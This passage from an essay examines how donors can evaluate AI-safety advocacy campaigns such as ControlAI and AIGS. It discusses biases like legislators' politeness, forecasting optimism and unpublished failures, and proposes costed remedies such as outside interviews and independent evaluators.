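A legislator may sign a statement just to be polite. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people felt pressure to follow advice they had reason to doubt, because refusing would have suggested that they distrusted the adviser. The pressure eased when they could decline out of the adviser's sight. ControlAI's staff ask for support face to face. Legislators who can answer later by email are freer to say no, so support that arrives a week after a meeting is better evidence of agreement than a promise made during it.

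One reader of ControlAI's plan worried that politicians may reassure campaigners and then say equally reassuring things to people who believe the opposite. AIGS reports that growing numbers of Canadian parliamentarians and officials have expressed "sincere concern" after briefings, but that superintelligence has not become a political priority in Ottawa. The concerned people may lack power, or they may have been less concerned than they sounded. A campaign that counts only what people told it can't distinguish between these explanations, and will tend to overestimate its support.

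### Optimism

People who know a field mostly through its published successes expect too much from the next attempt. Before releasing their results, DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to guess the average effect of the nudge units' trials. The median guess was 4 percentage points, nearly three times the true figure of 1.4. Among people who worked on nudges professionally, the median guess was 1.95 points.

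This is only mildly encouraging for lobbyists' forecasts. The nudge units ran trials with control groups and recorded every result, so their staff had plenty of chances to learn how small the effects were. Campaigners for an international ban on superintelligence have had no such feedback.

ControlAI expects to repeat its British success in most other G7 countries, even allowing for bad luck, but larger programmes tend to lose features that made the small ones work. Academic nudges had larger effects than government ones partly because academics used more face-to-face contact, while governments relied more on letters and emails. ControlAI could similarly end up with less direct contact with legislators if it grows mostly in the United States, where its advocates already meet far more congressional staff than members.

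Several of AIGS's plans went wrong. It expected to have ten months to prepare for Canada's 2025 election, but the election was called early and it had only three. Its public coalition failed to attract attention, and five months of work on a national conversation about AI ended without a major sponsor. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) rechecked one of the charity evaluator's past grants and found that each dollar had done twice as much good as expected, partly because the money had bought more than planned. GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen concluded that such estimates are "pretty noisy".

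### Campaigns that fail quietly

Donors rarely hear about the campaigns that achieved nothing. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academics write up and publish nudge trials without a significant result only about a tenth of the time, though that figure is uncertain. Suppose advocates behave the same way and 3 of 23 campaigns succeed. If they publish all three successes and a tenth of the 20 failures, a donor will read about five campaigns and see a success rate of 60 percent, when the true rate is 13 percent.

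AI advocates have published some frank accounts of failure, but in unusual circumstances. AIGS described its abandoned projects and near-bankruptcy after its most successful winter, in a post that asked for donations. CAIP's former staff explained its mistakes while arguing that donors should fund more advocacy and that someone should found a "CAIP 2.0". A group that closes without a successor in mind has little reason to publish such an account, and often has no staff left to write one.

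### When demanding results is the mistake

Conversely, a donor who insists on measurable results can undervalue good work. The former CAIP employee argues that funders favour groups with immediate, concrete outputs, which disadvantages ambitious advocacy because its benefits are diffuse and slow to appear. Much of the work also has to stay private. A congressional office that accepts a lobbyist's wording may not want anyone to know, and if the group publicised the edit to impress donors, the office might never accept another.

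Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns to show how little an evaluator can learn from visible progress. Advocates of health care reform worked for decades, failed in the early 1990s and won in 2010. Advocates of a limit on carbon emissions used a similar strategy for more than ten years, with support from large companies and a film by a former vice president, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck.

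In Firetail's interview *A shield not a sword*, Teles compares political opportunity to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Nearly every day nothing happens, whatever advocates do. Only a group that has prepared can use an opportunity when it comes, but until then outsiders can't tell that group from one that is wasting its money.

Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to evaluate organisations instead of individual projects. They suggest that people close to the politics judge whether a group can adapt, over the longest practical period and across all of a funder's grants. CAIP would have looked better by this standard, since it was still building relationships when its money ran out. But if a lack of results never counts against a group, its funder can never learn that it has failed. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that these evaluators are also likely to be friends or rivals of the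 people they judge. And donors who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait decades to find out which groups were well prepared.

Evaluators can check some private work without making it public. CAIP could have shown a trusted evaluator the drafts of the three bills it helped to change and its emails to the offices involved. For work that takes longer to show results, an evaluator could count how often congressional staff contact a group without being asked, since staff who were only being polite have no reason to get back in touch.

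### Remedies and their costs

The costs in the table are rough guesses based on the earlier assumption of £100,000 per staff-year. The estimate of about £2,500 per interview assumes that an outsider needs as much time to arrange one as ControlAI needs for a briefing.

| Remedy | Biases it addresses | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts published in advance | Choosing measures afterwards; optimism | A few days' work | Campaigns may aim low |
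| Publishing refusals | Silence about failure | A few days' work, with good records | Closed groups publish nothing |
| Rules for sharing credit | Double counting | A few days' work for each group | Rewards exaggeration; causes resentment |
| Outsiders interview 30 legislators | Politeness; exaggerated credit | About £75,000 | Legislators may be guarded |
| An independent evaluator for six months | Conflict of interest | About £50,000 | Depends on continued funding |

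Wolf and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their plans before they begin. A campaign that publishes forecasts could do the same by saying in advance what result it would regard as a failure. But if donors punish missed forecasts, a sensible campaign will forecast less than it expects to achieve. Teles has a similar worry in the Firetail interview, that measuring helps an organisation improve but tends to become an audit once a donor looks at the same measure. Donors can reduce this problem by judging forecasts that were far too low as harshly as those that were far too high.

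About half of the British legislators ControlAI briefed did not sign, and nobody outside the organisation knows why. Some may have disagreed about the risk, while others may have avoided public statements in general or never replied. ControlAI could easily publish totals for each reason without naming anyone. To learn about groups that close, donors would need to keep a public list of every campaign they fund from the day it starts. The nudge units kept such a record of their trials, and without it DellaVigna and Linos could not have discovered how misleading the published trials were.

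Interviewers should talk to legislators who refused as well as those who signed, and should start with open questions, such as which threats worry the legislator most and who has influenced their views. A legislator who brings up superintelligence unprompted gives better evidence than one who agrees that ControlAI's briefing was useful. Briefing legislators in a random order can help establish what would have happened without the campaign, which even good interviews can't do.

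An outside evaluator needs protection from the people whose work they judge. Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), costs no more each year than some single aid programmes spend on monitoring and evaluation, and it has helped to weed out bad projects, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. But ICAI relies on the Foreign Office, whose spending it examines, for services such as recruitment. In the year covered by ICAI's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026), the government reviewed whether to keep ICAI and then cut its programme budget by 40 percent. An evaluator of AI advocacy would be safer with several years of funding in advance, from donors who don't also run or advise the campaigns.

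Small groups can't pay for this themselves. A £50,000 evaluation would have cost more than AIGS's entire revenue in 2025, so donors would have to fund one evaluator for several groups. If ControlAI reaches the budget of $50 million a year it hopes for, the evaluator and the 30 interviews together would cost about 0.3 percent of that.
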